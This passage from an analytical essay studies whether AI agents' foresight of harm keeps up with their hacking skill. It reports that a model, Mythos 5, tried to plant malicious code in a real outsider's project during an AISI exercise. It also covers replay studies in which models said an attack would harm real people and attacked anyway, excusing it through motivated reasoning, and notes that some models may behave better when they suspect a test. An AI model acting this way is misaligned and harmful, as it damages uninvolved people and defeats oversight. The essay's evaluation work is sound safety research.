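The method works only if someone lists the right circumstances. In the example, the agent has to realise that it matters whether the server was already failing. Anticipating side effects consists largely of thinking of the relevant circumstance, which a forecasting question usually supplies. The results on conditional questions and in the Freeciv games are also discouraging. This premise has the weakest support of those about measurement, and it would still be weak if every benchmark had a perfect scale.

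### When a model foresees harm and acts anyway

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

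In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

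After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. With 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This result, found in six of the seven models, depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

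One explanation is that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it during the task. A direct question makes a model think about harm, but the task may not. When models attacked, they explicitly reasoned about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, a reminder at the right moment might help, as it did in Zhang's time-travel experiment.

A reminder is less likely to help a model that considers the harm and finds a reason to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them concluded that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. If they are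 right, a more capable model might produce more convincing excuses.

There is also evidence that foresight can restrain a model. The instruction not to attack worked in 22 of 25 runs, so Mythos 5 didn't ignore everything it read. In a larger test of 100 simulated scenarios, the researchers measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs | Usual reason for holding back |
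|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model that holds back because an attack would be harmful must have recognised the harm. But Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also suspected more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it concluded that its tool results were fabricated.

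The practical obstacles included being unable to create an account. If such obstacles are the main thing holding a model back, better hacking skill could lead directly to more harm, even if the model's foresight improved just as fast. All these results come from hacking exercises and rely heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal everything that influenced their actions.

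Let f be the share of harmful actions that an agent recognises as harmful, and h the share of recognised harms that it then avoids. If it takes every harmful action that it fails to recognise, then:

share of harmful actions taken = 1 − f·h

Raising foresight (f) from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the share from 55% to 19% when h is 0.9, but only from 90% to 82% when h is 0.2.

### The argument that foresight has caught up

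The opposite argument is that foresight isn't lagging, because AI forecasts are now as good as those of elite humans. This argument handles units better than the original one, because AI's forecasts can be ranked against those of a fixed group of people without a common scale for forecasting and coding. The dates when AI reached a high human level also give little support to the idea that foresight lags. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest hacking tasks in spring 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity with superforecasters in July. The two standards aren't equivalent, but by this loose measure AI reached a high human level in both skills within a few months of each other.

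Whether an AI system has caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters depends on elicitation. The best systems have, but most agents don't use such systems. In summer 2026, only the ten best bots came close to the professionals. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind, slightly worse than the best ten did in the third quarter of 2024.

The evidence for equality is also weaker than the small gap suggests. The best ten trail the professionals by 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly 6.5 points behind to 6 ahead. The data rule out a gap as large as the 20 points seen in mid-2025, but either side could still have a modest lead. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

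The opposite argument is no stronger than the original on the remaining premises. An agent that forecasts elections as well as a superforecaster may still be unable to foresee what its own commands will do, and in the AISI replay some models attacked despite recognising the harm. Parity with superforecasters is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI is generally bad at prediction, but it does little to show that agents are safe.

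The two arguments can also both be right, because one is about how fast skills grow and the other is about the level a single skill has reached. AI could match the best human forecasters while its hacking skill grew faster than its forecasting skill.

### How much foresight is enough?

Whether an agent is safe to use depends on whether it has enough foresight for the power it holds, meaning the damage that its mistakes could do. A growth rate can't settle that, because it gives no level for either. The expected damage in a year is

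n × D × m

where n is how many times the agent has a chance to do something harmful, D is the average damage if it does, and m is the share of those times that it goes ahead, 1 − f·h in the earlier formula. If people will tolerate damage of L a year, m can be no higher than L / (n × D). Each time the damage per mistake doubles, the agent has to halve its error rate to stay within the same limit.

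Unlike benchmarks, this gives a rate for converting between capabilities, but only for a particular agent in a particular job. Suppose two agents each have 100 chances a year to do something harmful, and each agent's power doubles in a year.

| | Damage per mistake | Share of harmful actions taken | Expected damage a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping agent, now | $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
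| Bookkeeping agent, next year | $2,000 | 8% | $16,000 | $50,000 |
| Payments agent, now | $10 million | 20% | $200 million | $1 million |
| Payments agent, next year | $20 million | 5% | $100 million | $1 million |

The bookkeeping agent's error rate falls by only a fifth while its power doubles, so its foresight is growing more slowly than its power. Its foresight is still good enough, because the agent works on files with backups, so its mistakes do little damage. The payments agent's error rate halves twice while its power doubles once, which means its foresight is growing faster than its power. But its foresight is not yet good enough, because its expected damage next year is a hundred times the limit.

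Relative growth shows where each agent is heading. If these rates continue, the bookkeeping agent will exceed its limit in about two and a half years, and the payments agent will take almost seven years to get within its own. But the growth rates alone would suggest that the bookkeeping agent is the more urgent concern now, even though only the payments agent is currently over its limit.

The payments agent also needs to act on what it foresees. With next year's power, it would have to take no more than one harmful action in 2,000. If it ignored even one foreseen harm in 1,000, it would exceed that limit despite perfect foresight.

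Nobody knows n, D or m precisely for a real agent, but people can lower D without making the agent wiser. Anthropic notes that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which used to be its standard practice in hacking tests. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Restrictions don't fully determine an agent's power, because an agent that is skilled at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it. It therefore needs more foresight as its hacking improves, even if its permissions stay the same. This is the best reason to keep comparing how fast hacking and foresight grow. For this comparison, the useful measure of hacking is how much damage an agent could do from inside its restrictions, which task length doesn't show.

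Average damage can also be misleading if a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 possible mistakes would cost $1,000 each and the other would cost $1 billion. An agent that makes only the $1 billion mistake has the same 1% error rate as an agent that makes only one of the $1,000 mistakes, but does a million times as much damage.
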